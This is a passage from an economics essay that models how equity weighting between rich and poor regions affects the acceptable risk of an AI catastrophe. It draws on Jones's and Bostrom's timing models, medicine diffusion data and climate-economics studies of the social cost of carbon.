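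*Optimal Carbon Prices* compares Negishi weights to "one dollar, one vote" and equal counting to "one person, one vote". For carbon prices the comparison needs several simplifying assumptions, but in this model it is exact when AI raises all incomes at the same rate. With 10% growth everywhere, the rich region on its own would choose 40 years and the poor region 63. Averaging these by population gives 59.6 years, and by consumption 48.3.

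The longest periods in the table are hard to believe. After 59.6 years of 10% growth, everyone consumes nearly 400 times as much as at the start. In the last row, the poor region overtakes the rich one after 46 years and ends up more than three times as rich, because the formula keeps its growth at 15% even after it has caught up. A more sensible formula would slow its growth to 10% when incomes meet. Under both methods, use of the AI would then stop after 46 years, at a total risk of 37%, so equity weights would no longer affect the length of use. Until then, the poor region's faster growth justifies continuing. Afterwards, everyone has the same income and a v of 10.6, which is above the stopping point of 10.

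Oddly, the formula also implies that safer AI leads to a higher total risk, because a lower δ extends the run so much. The total approaches 63% as the annual danger approaches zero. This depends on log utility, under which wellbeing has no ceiling. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that with realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity may refuse to develop AI capable of replacing all human labour if its extinction risk cannot be cut to zero. In their analysis, this result is overturned only if wellbeing can rise without limit. The lengths in the table are therefore best read as a comparison between the two ways of counting people, not as advice on how long to run a dangerous AI.

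### Growth that would have come anyway

The formula for T* assumes that incomes stay constant unless the AI is running. In Jones's one-time gamble, consumption instead grows at the baseline rate g0 without AI, and at gAI if humanity takes the gamble and survives.

Under log utility, wellbeing starts at v and rises by g each year. With a discount rate of r, this rising stream is worth as much as a constant wellbeing of v + g/r. The gamble breaks even when the value of the AI path, multiplied by the chance of surviving, equals the value of the baseline path:

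acceptable risk = 1 − (v + g0/r)/(v + gAI/r)

Jones uses an effective discount rate of 2%, with 1% for time preference and 1% for ordinary mortality. For the rich region, with v = 6, baseline growth of 2% and AI growth of 10%, the acceptable risk is 1 − 7/11, or 36%. This is close to Jones's 35% for near-log utility.

Besides delivering part of the gain without any gamble, baseline growth makes the future that a catastrophe would destroy more valuable.

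In the next table, AI lifts growth to 10% in both regions, the rich region's baseline stays at 2%, and only the poor region's baseline varies.

| Baseline growth in the poor region | Poor region's own limit | World's acceptable risk, Negishi weights | World's acceptable risk, everyone counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 43% | 54% |
| 2% | 46% | 39% | 44% |
| 3.7% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 6% | 23% | 32% | 25% |

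If the poor region would stagnate without AI, counting everyone equally raises the world's acceptable risk from 43% to 54%. If the region would grow at 6% without AI, counting everyone equally lowers acceptable risk from 32% to 25%. AI brings everyone to the same growth rate in both cases, but in the second it adds only four percentage points to the poor region's growth and eight to the rich region's. Whether equal counting raises or lowers acceptable risk depends on how much growth AI adds, so a forecast that poor countries will grow quickly with AI is not enough without a forecast of how they would grow without it.

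In the last row, AI makes both regions richer but also stops the poor region from catching up. Without AI, the poor region grows at 6% and the rich region at 2%, so the tenfold gap in consumption would close in about 58 years. With AI, both grow at 10% and the gap never closes. If AI had instead added eight points to growth in both regions, raising the poor region's growth from 6% to 14%, the poor region's limit would be 37%, almost the same as the rich region's.

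Baseline growth of 6% forever is optimistic, since poor countries tend to slow down as their incomes approach those of rich ones. If the poor region's baseline growth falls to 2% once it has caught up, its limit rises from 23% to 30%. That is still below the rich region's 36%, so the direction of equity weighting's effect does not change.

The 3.7% crossover is not very sensitive to the discount rate. Halving the discount rate to 1% lowers the crossover to 3.2%, and doubling it to 4% raises the crossover to 4.2%. Under these assumptions, the answer depends on whether the poor countries that AI would help were already set to grow at more than 3% or 4% a year. The historical record of convergence provides some evidence on this, but it differs greatly between countries and periods.

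### When catch-up comes late

AI might widen the income gap between countries before narrowing it. Rich economies could adopt AI first, while poor ones wait for electricity, skills or cheaper services. Jones does not consider this case, but the same method applies.

Suppose that the poor region keeps growing at its baseline rate for τ years and then switches to AI growth. The AI path is then worth

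v + g0/r + e^(−rτ) × (gAI − g0)/r

The delay shrinks only the last term, AI's contribution. At a 2% discount rate, a 35-year delay halves it. But everyone faces the danger from the start, so the poor region bears the risk before it gets the growth.

The next table gives the poor region's own limit when its baseline growth is 2%. In the middle column, its growth rises to 10% after the delay, which matches the rich region's rate, so the income gap that opened during the delay never closes. In the last column, its growth rises to 15% until the two regions' incomes meet, and both then grow at 10%.

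| Delay before AI growth reaches the poor region | Poor region's limit, then 10% growth | Poor region's limit, then 15% growth until incomes meet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 54% |
| 20 years | 36% | 46% |
| 40 years | 28% | 37% |
| 60 years | 20% | 29% |

The rich region's limit is 36% throughout, so equity weighting raises the world's acceptable risk wherever the poor region's limit is higher than that. If the poor region eventually matches rich growth but never catches up, equity weighting starts to lower acceptable risk when the delay reaches about 20 years. If the poor region catches up completely, that happens at about 42 years, and a 20-year delay leaves its limit at 46%, the same as if it had grown at 10% from the start. Temporary divergence therefore does not by itself mean that concern for the poor should make society more cautious.

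The acceptable risk also depends on when poor countries catch up, not just whether they do. With a 20-year delay, the gap in consumption first widens from tenfold to about fiftyfold, and incomes meet only after 98 years. With a 40-year delay, they meet after 150 years, and discounting leaves very little of the later gain.

A lower discount rate makes late gains count for more. At 1%, the region that never closes the gap could wait about 34 years, instead of 20, before equity weighting lowered acceptable risk rather than raising it. People who value the wellbeing of future generations as much as that of people alive today will therefore be more willing to treat late catch-up as a reason to accept risk. But late catch-up is a reason to accept risk only if it depends on AI, because a lower discount rate also gives more weight to the growth that poor countries would have had without AI.

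The 2% rate applies to wellbeing. Discounting future dollars requires a different rate, which depends on whether poor countries catch up. Gollier (2010), in *Discounting, Inequalities and Economic Convergence*, considers an investment whose costs and benefits everyone shares equally. If relative inequality is permanent, it has no effect on the discount rate under standard utility functions, including the logarithm. If poor countries are expected to catch up, the rate rises from less than 2% to more than 6% in Gollier's calibration, because a dollar adds much less wellbeing when fewer of the people sharing it are poor.

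The two-region world gives a similar result. Suppose rich consumption grows at 2% a year and the poor region catches up in 50 years. Leaving aside time preference, the discount rate for a dollar shared equally is 6.3%, compared with 2% if the gap stays the same. Using the 2% rate while forecasting catch-up would value future dollars as if the poor were still poor, which repeats the error of fixed weights. The 6.3% rate does not apply directly to AI's gains, because countries will not share them equally. Comparing each region's wellbeing with and without AI avoids choosing a single discount rate for dollars.

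## Longer lives and priority for the worst off

AI may bring cures and slower ageing as well as higher incomes. In Jones's calculations, longer lives can raise the acceptable risk far more than extra consumption does. Health gains may also be distributed differently from income gains, because a country can share in AI's growth without getting the medical treatments AI makes possible.

### Why longer lives justify more risk

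A catastrophe takes away years of life. Extra income has diminishing returns, but an extra year of life is worth as much as a year lost. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk.

In Jones's one-time gamble, people have a 1% chance of dying each year without AI, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the results if AI raises growth to 10% and also halves mortality, which doubles life expectancy.

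| Curvature γ | Acceptable risk, mortality unchanged | Acceptable risk, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near-log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, most of the 29% comes from health. Halving mortality without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. With future years discounted at 1%, a person can expect the equivalent of 50 years of life at the old death rate and 67 at the new one, so a gamble between 67 years and none is better than a certain 50 if the chance of none is below 25%. The value of a life-year, v, cancels out because it multiplies both the years gained and the years lost.

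Caring more about the future lowers the risk that consumption gains can justify but raises the risk that longer lives can justify. Jones considers an AI that delivers infinite consumption at γ = 2. Lower discounting cuts the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if mortality halves. Lower mortality also makes the population grow faster in this model, but Jones shows that the result does not depend on this growth. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

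Unequal access to medicine can reverse the effect of equity weighting even when incomes grow equally. Suppose AI raises growth from 2% to 10% in both regions of the two-region world, with log utility and the same initial mortality. If AI also halves mortality in both regions, counting everyone equally raises the acceptable risk from 61% under Negishi weights to 65%. If AI halves mortality only in the rich region, counting everyone equally lowers the acceptable risk from 56% to 49%.

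### Bostrom's argument for the old, sick and poor

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases the case for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) mainly on longer life. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means considering only the interests of people already alive. On this view, he argues, building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

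The simplest version of the argument is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. That implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If L0 is the expected remaining life without superintelligence and L1 is the figure after a successful launch, then

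acceptable risk = 1 − L0/L1

With 40 and 1,400 years, the threshold is 97%. If AI added only 20 years, it would be 33%. Bostrom also allows for better lives, and doubling the quality of life without lengthening it would justify a risk of 50%.

The exact lifespan matters little, since 400 years instead of 1,400 would still give a threshold of 90%. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", though IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that he gave a similar range, 1,200 to 1,400 years, in November. Discounting matters much more than lifespan. At 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the threshold falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the extra centuries are too distant to count for much.

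In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research can reduce the danger over time. The best course in many of them is to move quickly to the required capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. He does not conclude that society should launch at a 97% risk.

Bostrom thinks a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the wellbeing of the worst off, should favour an earlier AI launch than someone who weights everyone's wellbeing equally. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from a transformed world. Many of the old and the sick would also die while waiting for the risk to fall.

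### Young populations in poor countries

This argument would be weaker if poor people had more years left on average than rich people, because they would then have more to lose from an early catastrophe and more time to wait. Bostrom considers this possibility, since poor countries have young populations, and rejects it. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He accepts that the gap narrows considerably when measured by the remaining years of people now alive, but says that it does not close or reverse.

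A rough calculation suggests instead that people in poor countries have more years left to live, on average, than people in rich ones. Life expectancy is about 65 and the median age about 19 in low-income countries, compared with about 81 and 41 in high-income countries. Subtracting median age from life expectancy, as Bostrom does for the world as a whole, leaves 46 years for the poor and 40 for the rich. This probably understates the remaining years in poor countries, where many infant deaths lower life expectancy at birth, because people now alive have already survived that risk.

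The correction weakens one part of the prioritarian argument but doesn't overturn it. With 46 years left instead of 40, the threshold in the simple model is still 97%, and at a 3% discount rate it falls only from 44% to 41%. Poor people could still gain more from a better quality of life.

Prioritarians also have to decide what makes someone badly off. If the measure is remaining years, the old are worst off, which favours an earlier launch. If it is total lifespan, Bostrom thinks the old still tend to be worst off in rich countries, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. He finds the answer unclear for poor countries because of their high infant mortality. On a third view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. That would give priority to the young and favour a much later launch. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing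 that long lives seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

### When treatment arrives late or never

All of these arguments assume that AI will lengthen and improve the lives of the worst off. If it does neither for a group, L1 equals L0 and the group's acceptable risk is zero, however poor or sick its members are. Giving that group extra weight can only lower the world's acceptable risk.

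An average over the whole population can hide this. If the richest 15% of people got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, average life expectancy would be 244 years. Under the formula, a risk of 84% would then be acceptable, even though 85% of people would face the danger and gain nothing.

Late access is an intermediate case. Suppose a group faces the risk of catastrophe at launch but has to wait τ years for the treatments. With Bostrom's constant death rate of one in 40 a year, its life expectancy after a successful launch is

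L1 = 40 + e^(−τ/40) × (1,400 − 40)

The exponential term is the chance of surviving the delay. About 61% of people would survive a 20-year delay, which gives a life expectancy of 865 years and an acceptable risk of 95%. Without discounting, even a long delay barely changes the acceptable risk.

The next table applies the formula to the two-region world and adds a 3% discount rate. It ignores income gains and assumes everyone starts with 40 years left to live. The rich region gets the treatments at launch, so its own limit is 44% throughout. The third column values life-years in dollars, as in the unweighted test, so a rich person's year counts about 16 times as much as a poor person's.

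| Delay in the poor region | Poor region's own limit | World's acceptable risk, life-years valued in dollars | World's acceptable risk, life-years counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| 10 years | 31% | 41% | 34% |
| 20 years | 21% | 40% | 26% |
| 40 years | 8% | 38% | 16% |
| Never | 0% | 37% | 11% |

With lifespan, any delay makes equal counting the more cautious method, because v cancels out of each region's limit. With income, a lower v allowed poor countries to gain somewhat less than rich ones before equity weights reduced the acceptable risk. Having fewer years left to live would give the poor a small allowance of the same kind. If they had 35 years left and the rich 45, the poor region's limit would stay above the rich region's for delays of up to about four years.

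In the last row, giving a poor person's life-year twice the weight of a rich person's would cut the acceptable risk from 11% to 6%. Bostrom expects prioritarian weighting to have the opposite effect.

Late access can also reverse the preference for an early launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year. At a 3% discount rate, the best wait before launch in Bostrom's timing model is 2.6 years for people who get the treatments immediately. Adapting the model to a 20-year delay in access raises the best wait to about 10 years, and a 40-year delay raises it to about 19. People who will never get the treatments, and gain nothing else from the launch, should prefer that it never happens.

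Assuming a constant death rate obscures who loses most from late access. Most 20-year-olds in a poor country would survive a 20-year wait, but few 75-year-olds would. The old and sick, who in Bostrom's argument are least able to wait for superintelligence, are also least able to wait for its medicines.

Prioritarian weights, like equity weights, become outdated once people gain. Someone with 1,400 years ahead of them is no longer badly off, so the later centuries should count for less. If the moral value of a life rose with the square root of its remaining length, the simple threshold would fall from 97% to 83%, or from 44% to 25% with discounting at 3%. Bostrom models a milder version as diminishing returns to the individual and finds that it makes the best launch date somewhat later. But he assigns priority by how people would fare without superintelligence, which leaves out the fall in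 their priority once they have gained.

### Criticisms and replies

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, smith sfu ca, challenges the assumption that everyone gets a longer life. Among other obstacles, elites could capture the treatments, whole countries could be excluded, and the treatments could spread slowly. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005. (The comment misplaces a decimal and gives 40.00005.) The acceptable risk would then be about one in 80,000.

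Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but says that such questions "fall outside the scope of this paper". That limit is reasonable for a paper about timing, but the prioritarian conclusion depends on who benefits. The paper also says that medical advances made shortly before superintelligence would need time for clinical trials and then more time to reach people worldwide. In the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion, Bostrom adds that expensive longevity treatments would struggle to have a global impact. Superintelligence might well shorten these delays, but the simple model assumes there are none after a successful launch.

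Another commenter points out that the simple model treats a 97% chance of everyone dying as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying. Bostrom replies that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it leaves out distribution. He adds that killing a random part of the population would produce very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance of survival beforehand. The same concern applies to a successful launch whose treatments reach only some people.

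In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to counting only the wellbeing of people now alive. Many people care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

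Bostrom partially answers similar objections. He treats the person-affecting view as one element of a more plausible position, not as the whole of ethics. He says that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents favours an earlier one. He also says that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever makes the decision, just as it can inform a patient considering surgery. Unlike that patient, however, people in a country with no say over superintelligence cannot refuse it.

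Even modest concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. One commenter reran Bostrom's model without discounting, again with an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. People who care only about themselves would do best to wait eight months. Those willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely would wait 11 years, and could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

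### How quickly medicines have reached poor countries

Antiretroviral drugs for HIV are a useful precedent because they turned a usually fatal infection into a manageable one. Effective combinations came into use in rich countries in 1996. In late 2003, when the World Health Organization launched a campaign to widen access, about 400,000 people in developing countries were taking the drugs, out of roughly six million who needed them. About half of all people with HIV worldwide were on treatment by 2016, and about three-quarters by 2023. (Part of the later rise reflects a change in medical advice, which had previously reserved the drugs for sicker patients.)

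A year of HIV treatment cost $10,000 or more around 2000, but in 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for about $350, so manufacturing cost was not the main obstacle. Most patients in poor countries still had to wait for foreign aid and for clinics that could test and treat them. An AI that made longevity drugs cheap to produce would remove only some of the barriers to access.

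Vaccines are easier to deliver than lifelong treatment, yet they have also arrived late in poor countries. The United States licensed a hepatitis B vaccine in 1981, but in 2000 only about 30% of the world's infants received the full course. Covid-19 vaccines reached some poor countries within months of their first use in rich ones, but by the end of 2021 fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with more than 70% in high-income countries.

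These cases make a delay of 10 to 20 years more plausible than immediate access, though superintelligence might speed up delivery as well as discovery. At a 3% discount rate, such a delay would put the poor region's own limit at 21% to 31%, compared with 44% for the rich region. Without discounting, the limits would be 95% to 96% for the poor region and 97% for the rich region, so permanent exclusion would matter far more than delay.

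Slow diffusion also means that poor countries can still expect health gains from existing medicine. Those gains belong in L0, just as baseline growth belongs in the forecast of incomes without AI. If AI would raise remaining life expectancy in a poor country to 60 years, the acceptable risk is 33% when people would otherwise have 40 years left, but 17% when ordinary medical progress would have raised those 40 years to 50 anyway.

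## What climate economics found when it ran the same calculation

Climate economists have weighted losses by income since the 1990s, mostly to estimate the social cost of carbon. This is the total damage that one more tonne of emissions does to people everywhere, now and in the future. A policy that avoids a tonne for less than this amount passes a cost-benefit test, so a higher figure justifies more caution. The estimates come from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the climate together. These models forecast the damage D in each region r and year t, and economists add it up like this:

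social cost of carbon = Σ D_rt × (c_ref / c_rt)^η × (1 + ρ)^(−t)

Here c_ref is consumption per person today in the reference region, c_rt is consumption in region r in year t, and ρ is the discount rate on wellbeing. The middle term is the equity weight, calculated from forecast incomes instead of today's.

Raising inequality aversion, η, therefore gives more weight to people poorer than the reference person and less to people who will be richer. Suppose a region's average income is a tenth of America's and the damage occurs there in 100 years. If incomes there grow at 2% a year, its people will still be poorer than Americans are today, and at η = 1 a dollar of damage gets a weight of 1.4. If incomes grow at 3%, they will be nearly twice as rich as today's Americans, and the weight is 0.5.

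### Why early studies disagreed

Hope (2008), in *Discount rates, equity weights and the social cost of carbon*, found that the social cost of carbon was higher without equity weights than with them. Hope used PAGE2002, a model also used for the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on climate economics (Hope and Newbery 2007, *Calculating the Social Cost of Carbon*). As η rose from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, the weights slightly increased the damage, but heavier discounting of a richer future reduced it by far more.

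Anthoff and colleagues usually found the opposite. They used FUND, a 16-region model that runs to 2300, with η = 1 and the United States as the reference. The table gives their results in dollars per tonne of carbon under five scenarios for population and growth. Dividing by 3.67 converts them to dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. A negative figure means an extra tonne does more good than harm.

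| Scenario | Unweighted, ρ = 0% | Weighted, ρ = 0% | Unweighted, ρ = 3% | Weighted, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUND default | 73.9 | 1,097.3 | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| A1B (fastest growth) | 26.3 | 269.4 | −3.8 | −31.6 |
| A2 (slowest growth) | 111.5 | 1,610.2 | −2.4 | 2.5 |
| B1 (smallest population) | 13.1 | 163.3 | −5.3 | −45.7 |
| B2 | 69.8 | 1,019.4 | −3.1 | −12.7 |

With no discounting of future wellbeing, equity weights multiply the damage by 10 to 15. With wellbeing discounted at 3%, they turn a net benefit into net damage in scenario A2 but increase the net benefit in three other scenarios. Equity weighting can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for cutting emissions, depending on which gains and losses reach poor regions and when.

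The two studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Setting η to zero in Hope's calculation removes both the equity weights and the discount for future growth. The unweighted figures from Anthoff and colleagues keep the growth discount within each region and remove only the weights between regions, so their comparison isolates the effect of distribution. Hope's result is correct when one number controls both the weights and the discount, but it does not show that concern for the poor makes climate damage less important.

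The effect of η also depends on growth. In the fast-growing A1B scenario with no discounting of wellbeing, raising η from 0.5 to 1.2 cuts the weighted estimate from $741 to $188. In the slow-growing A2 scenario, the same change raises it only slightly, from $1,681 to $1,732. *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty* points out that many people are not getting richer even where average income is rising, so the usual reason for discounting future losses does not apply to them.

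### Separating inequality between regions from inequality over time

Anthoff and Emmerling separate aversion to inequality between regions from aversion to inequality over time by adding up wellbeing in two steps. For each year, they first calculate the equally distributed equivalent, the consumption per person that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone received the same amount. They then add up these yearly figures using a separate number, θ, for aversion to inequality over time. The weight on a dollar of damage becomes

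(E_t / E_0)^(η − θ) × (c_ref / c_rt)^η × (1 + ρ)^(−t)

where E_t is the equally distributed equivalent in year t. If η equals θ, the first term disappears and the formula is the same as before. If η is zero, the equity weights disappear but the discount for average growth remains.

In the two-region world used earlier, average consumption is $9,400. With η = 0.7, the equally distributed equivalent is about $6,400, so the world could give up nearly a third of its consumption in return for perfect equality and be no worse off.

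Anthoff and Emmerling set η at 0.7, in line with an estimate based on how much foreign aid rich countries give, and θ at 1.5. They ran the calculation in FUND and RICE, Nordhaus's 12-region model. The results below are in 2014 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, with the United States as the reference.

| Discount rate on wellbeing | FUND, unweighted | FUND, weighted | RICE, unweighted | RICE, weighted |
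|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.5 | 43.6 | 63.1 | 157.1 |
| 1.5% | 3.0 | 7.6 | 15.7 | 41.2 |
| 3% | 0.3 | −0.6 | 6.6 | 18.0 |

The two models give different estimates of the damage, but in most cases the weights multiply the estimate by about 2.5 to 2.8. The exception is FUND at 3%, where the weights turn a small cost into a small benefit. Adding inequality between countries within each region changes little, lowering the central RICE figure from $41.2 to $39.5.

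The separation also explains why estimates that use a single η often follow a U-shaped curve. When η is low, raising it mainly increases the discount on the richer future, so the social cost of carbon falls. At higher values, the extra weight on poor regions has the larger effect, so the cost rises. With θ fixed at 1.5 and a 1.5% discount rate on wellbeing, raising η steadily increases the cost in both models when the United States is the reference.

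One objection to this approach is that foreign aid shows what rich governments choose to give, which may be less than they should. Anthoff and colleagues raise a similar concern about inferring ethical values from a tax system that could be unfair. A second objection is that income differences between people should count the same whether those people live in different places or at different times, a view that Zito Guerriero and colleagues report some philosophers and economists hold.

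For AI, separating the two numbers changes how much equity weights matter, but not whether they raise or lower acceptable risk. In the two-region example, using η = 0.7 for the weights and keeping the same values of v leaves the threshold for poor-country growth at 6.2%. The weighted acceptable risk rises from 0.37% to 0.61% if the poor gain nothing, and falls from 2.47% to 2.33% if they grow at 10%.

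### The newest estimates

Prest and colleagues calculated weights country by country in GIVE, one of the three models behind the official American estimate of $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With η = 1.4 and a 0.1% discount rate on wellbeing, their weighted estimate was more than $1,300 per tonne, nearly 8 times the unweighted estimate with the same discounting. This ratio was roughly 4 to 10 for η between 1 and 1.5, and more than 25 at η = 2.

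These estimates no longer guide American policy. The guidance that allowed equity weights was withdrawn, and according to *How Should We Value the Future?* (Kemp and Van Doren, 2025), an executive order signed in January 2025 directs federal agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon at all. Germany's official estimate used equity weights in 2024, according to Prest and colleagues. Researchers now use the method less often. In a database of 515 studies, Zito Guerriero and colleagues found equity weights in fewer than 5% of the papers published from 2020 to 2025.

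The eightfold increase partly reflects the choice of reference income. Median American income is above roughly the 90th percentile of world income, so almost everyone outside the United States gets a weight above 1. At η = 1.4, someone with about 23% of the reference income gets a weight of 8. If Americans pay to cut emissions, their costs have a weight of 1 and can be compared directly with the weighted damages. But if the people paying have 23% of American income, their costs also have a weight of 8, which cancels the increase.

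*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* applies equity weights to both climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions when it calculates the best carbon price. In RICE, counting everyone equally instead of using Negishi weights raises the best uniform global price in 2025 by about 15%. If prices can differ between countries, total emissions are 21% lower, because the extra cuts rich countries make are larger than the cuts poor countries avoid. The models and settings differ from those of Prest and colleagues, but much of the gap between their eightfold increase and this 15% one comes from counting poor countries' costs as well as their losses.

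That paper also derives a condition similar to the sign rule for AI risk. Counting everyone equally raises the worldwide carbon price if and only if poorer countries prefer a higher price than richer ones. In the simulations, the result comes mainly from Africa, because an extra tonne of emissions does the most damage there and its population grows fastest. Africa's preferred price is more than twice that of the United States. In the AI calculation, each region's own risk limit corresponds to its preferred carbon price.

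### Who bears the damage

Regional averages can hide the people who lose most. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) divided each of RICE's 12 regions into five income groups. It kept η at 2 and the discount rate on wellbeing at 1.5%, and varied only how it split each region's damage among the groups.

They describe the division with an income elasticity, the percentage by which a group's loss rises when its income is 1% higher. Their example has two equally large groups, earning $4,000 and $40,000 per person, that lose 5% of their combined income. The last column below adds the weighted loss at η = 2, using weights based on initial incomes, with the richer person as the reference.

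| Income elasticity of damage | Poorer person's loss | Richer person's loss | Total weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional to income) | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) | $22,000 |
| 0 (same dollar amount) | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) | $111,100 |
| −1 (inversely proportional) | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) | $200,200 |

The total dollar loss is $2,200 in every row, but the weighted loss rises ninefold. The weighted loss in the last row is still too low, because the first person's weight stays fixed as they get poorer. At η = 2, losing half of one's income is twice as bad as a calculation with the fixed weight shows.

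When damage is proportional to income, the full model gives almost the same carbon price as it does when it ignores inequality within regions. When damage is inversely proportional to income, the price is close to the one RICE produces with the Stern Review's much lower discounting. How the damage is divided can therefore matter as much as the long-disputed choice of how much to discount the future. If each group in a region loses the same dollar amount and there is no climate policy, the poorest fifth of people in Africa hardly benefit from growth, or eventually lose what they gained.

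Evidence on the elasticity is limited. Dennig and colleagues think it is probably below 1, and cite an estimate of 0.4 for damage from tropical storms. They also assume that people pay for emission cuts in proportion to their income. If higher energy bills took a larger share of poor people's income than of rich people's, the best carbon price would be lower.

Dennig and colleagues also calculate how much redistribution it would take to compensate the poor instead. If rich and poor lost equal dollar amounts, every region would need a 65% flat tax on consumption, paid back in equal amounts to everyone, to bring the best carbon price down to its level in the model without inequality. None of the transfers they tested from rich regions to poor ones lowered the price that far.

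### How fast poor countries grow

Climate damage arrives over decades, so its weight depends on how poor its victims will be by then. In RICE, poor regions close 10% of their remaining productivity gap each decade. *Optimal Climate Policy and the Future of World Economic Development* (Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues, 2019) tested slower and faster catch-up, combined with different population forecasts. It used η = 1.5 and a 1.5% discount rate on wellbeing.

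With high population growth and no productivity catch-up, the best carbon tax for 2015 rose from $90 to $200 per ton of carbon. Halving the rate of catch-up and using the United Nations' medium population forecast raised the tax by 36%. Removing catch-up alone had about the same effect as cutting the discount rate by half a percentage point.

If poor regions catch up more slowly, the best carbon tax is higher at first because the future victims of climate change are poorer. Later in the century it is lower, since a poorer world can afford to spend less on cutting emissions. A larger population in poor regions also raises the tax by increasing the number of victims. The best tax for 2025 is 65% higher under the United Nations' high population forecast than under its low one.

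### What carries over to AI

Incidence matters for AI in the same way, except that the gain is now what is unevenly distributed. Suppose AI raises the combined income of the same two groups, who earn $4,000 and $40,000, by 1% a year, or $440 for each pair of people, one from each group. The next table shows different ways of dividing that gain, with log utility and equity weights with η = 1.

| Income elasticity of AI's gain | Poorer person's rise in income | Richer person's rise in income | Acceptable annual risk, unweighted | Acceptable annual risk, weighted |
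|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11% | 1.09% | 0.17% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.17% | 0.21% |
| 0 | 5.5% | 0.55% | 0.17% | 0.62% |
| −1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.17% | 1.04% |

Extinction would take everything from everyone, a loss roughly proportional to income. Under log utility, the richer person, who has ten times the poorer person's income, has a dollar value of a life-year about 16 times as high, which implies an income elasticity of about 1.2. Equity weights raise the acceptable risk when the income elasticity of AI's gain is below 1.2 and lower it when it is above.

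In climate studies, equity weights usually support more caution because poor regions suffer a large share of the damage. That is no reason to expect the same for AI, since an AI catastrophe could kill rich and poor alike. But if the catastrophe fell short of extinction and hit poor countries hardest, equity weights could lower the acceptable risk, as in climate studies, even if AI raised all incomes by the same percentage.

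Future growth can also make a higher η affect climate and AI decisions in opposite ways. If people will be richer in the future, later climate damage matters less, so using a higher η for discounting weakens the case for cutting emissions. The later gains from AI also matter less if people are richer, while a catastrophe could come before they have enjoyed those gains. A higher η therefore lowers the acceptable catastrophe risk, as in Jones's results.

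Slow baseline growth in poor countries strengthens the case for preventing climate damage, because the victims will be poorer, but it also strengthens the case for accepting risk from AI if AI would raise those countries' growth.

The value of life also matters far more in the AI calculation than in the climate one. FUND values deaths from climate change alongside damage to farming, coasts and energy use, and one extra tonne of carbon barely changes anyone's income. In the extinction calculation, the value of life determines the entire loss, so uncertainty about v affects the whole result.

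Equity weights suit a decision-maker acting for the whole world, but national governments set most climate policy and could make the main decisions about AI. Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, argue that earlier weighting methods are inappropriate for a national government because they do not count domestic losses at their domestic value. If the weights are set relative to average world income, for example, the US government would count a dollar lost at home as less than a dollar.

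## What economic models predict about which countries gain from AI

Whether equity weights raise or lower the acceptable risk of catastrophe depends on how much AI raises incomes in poor countries compared with rich ones. Economists' predictions range from rapid catch-up by poor countries to a gap that never closes. They disagree partly because some model AI as a tool that makes existing work more productive, while others model AI that can do almost any job.

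### The IMF's estimates for the next decade

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), predicts that rich countries will gain the most. It attributes the gap to differences in exposure, preparedness and access. Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect, up to 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. Preparedness is a score for a country's digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is the ability to obtain chips, data and other AI technology.

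The calculation starts with an assumed productivity gain in a benchmark country and scales it for every other country:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness) / (benchmark exposure × benchmark preparedness) × access

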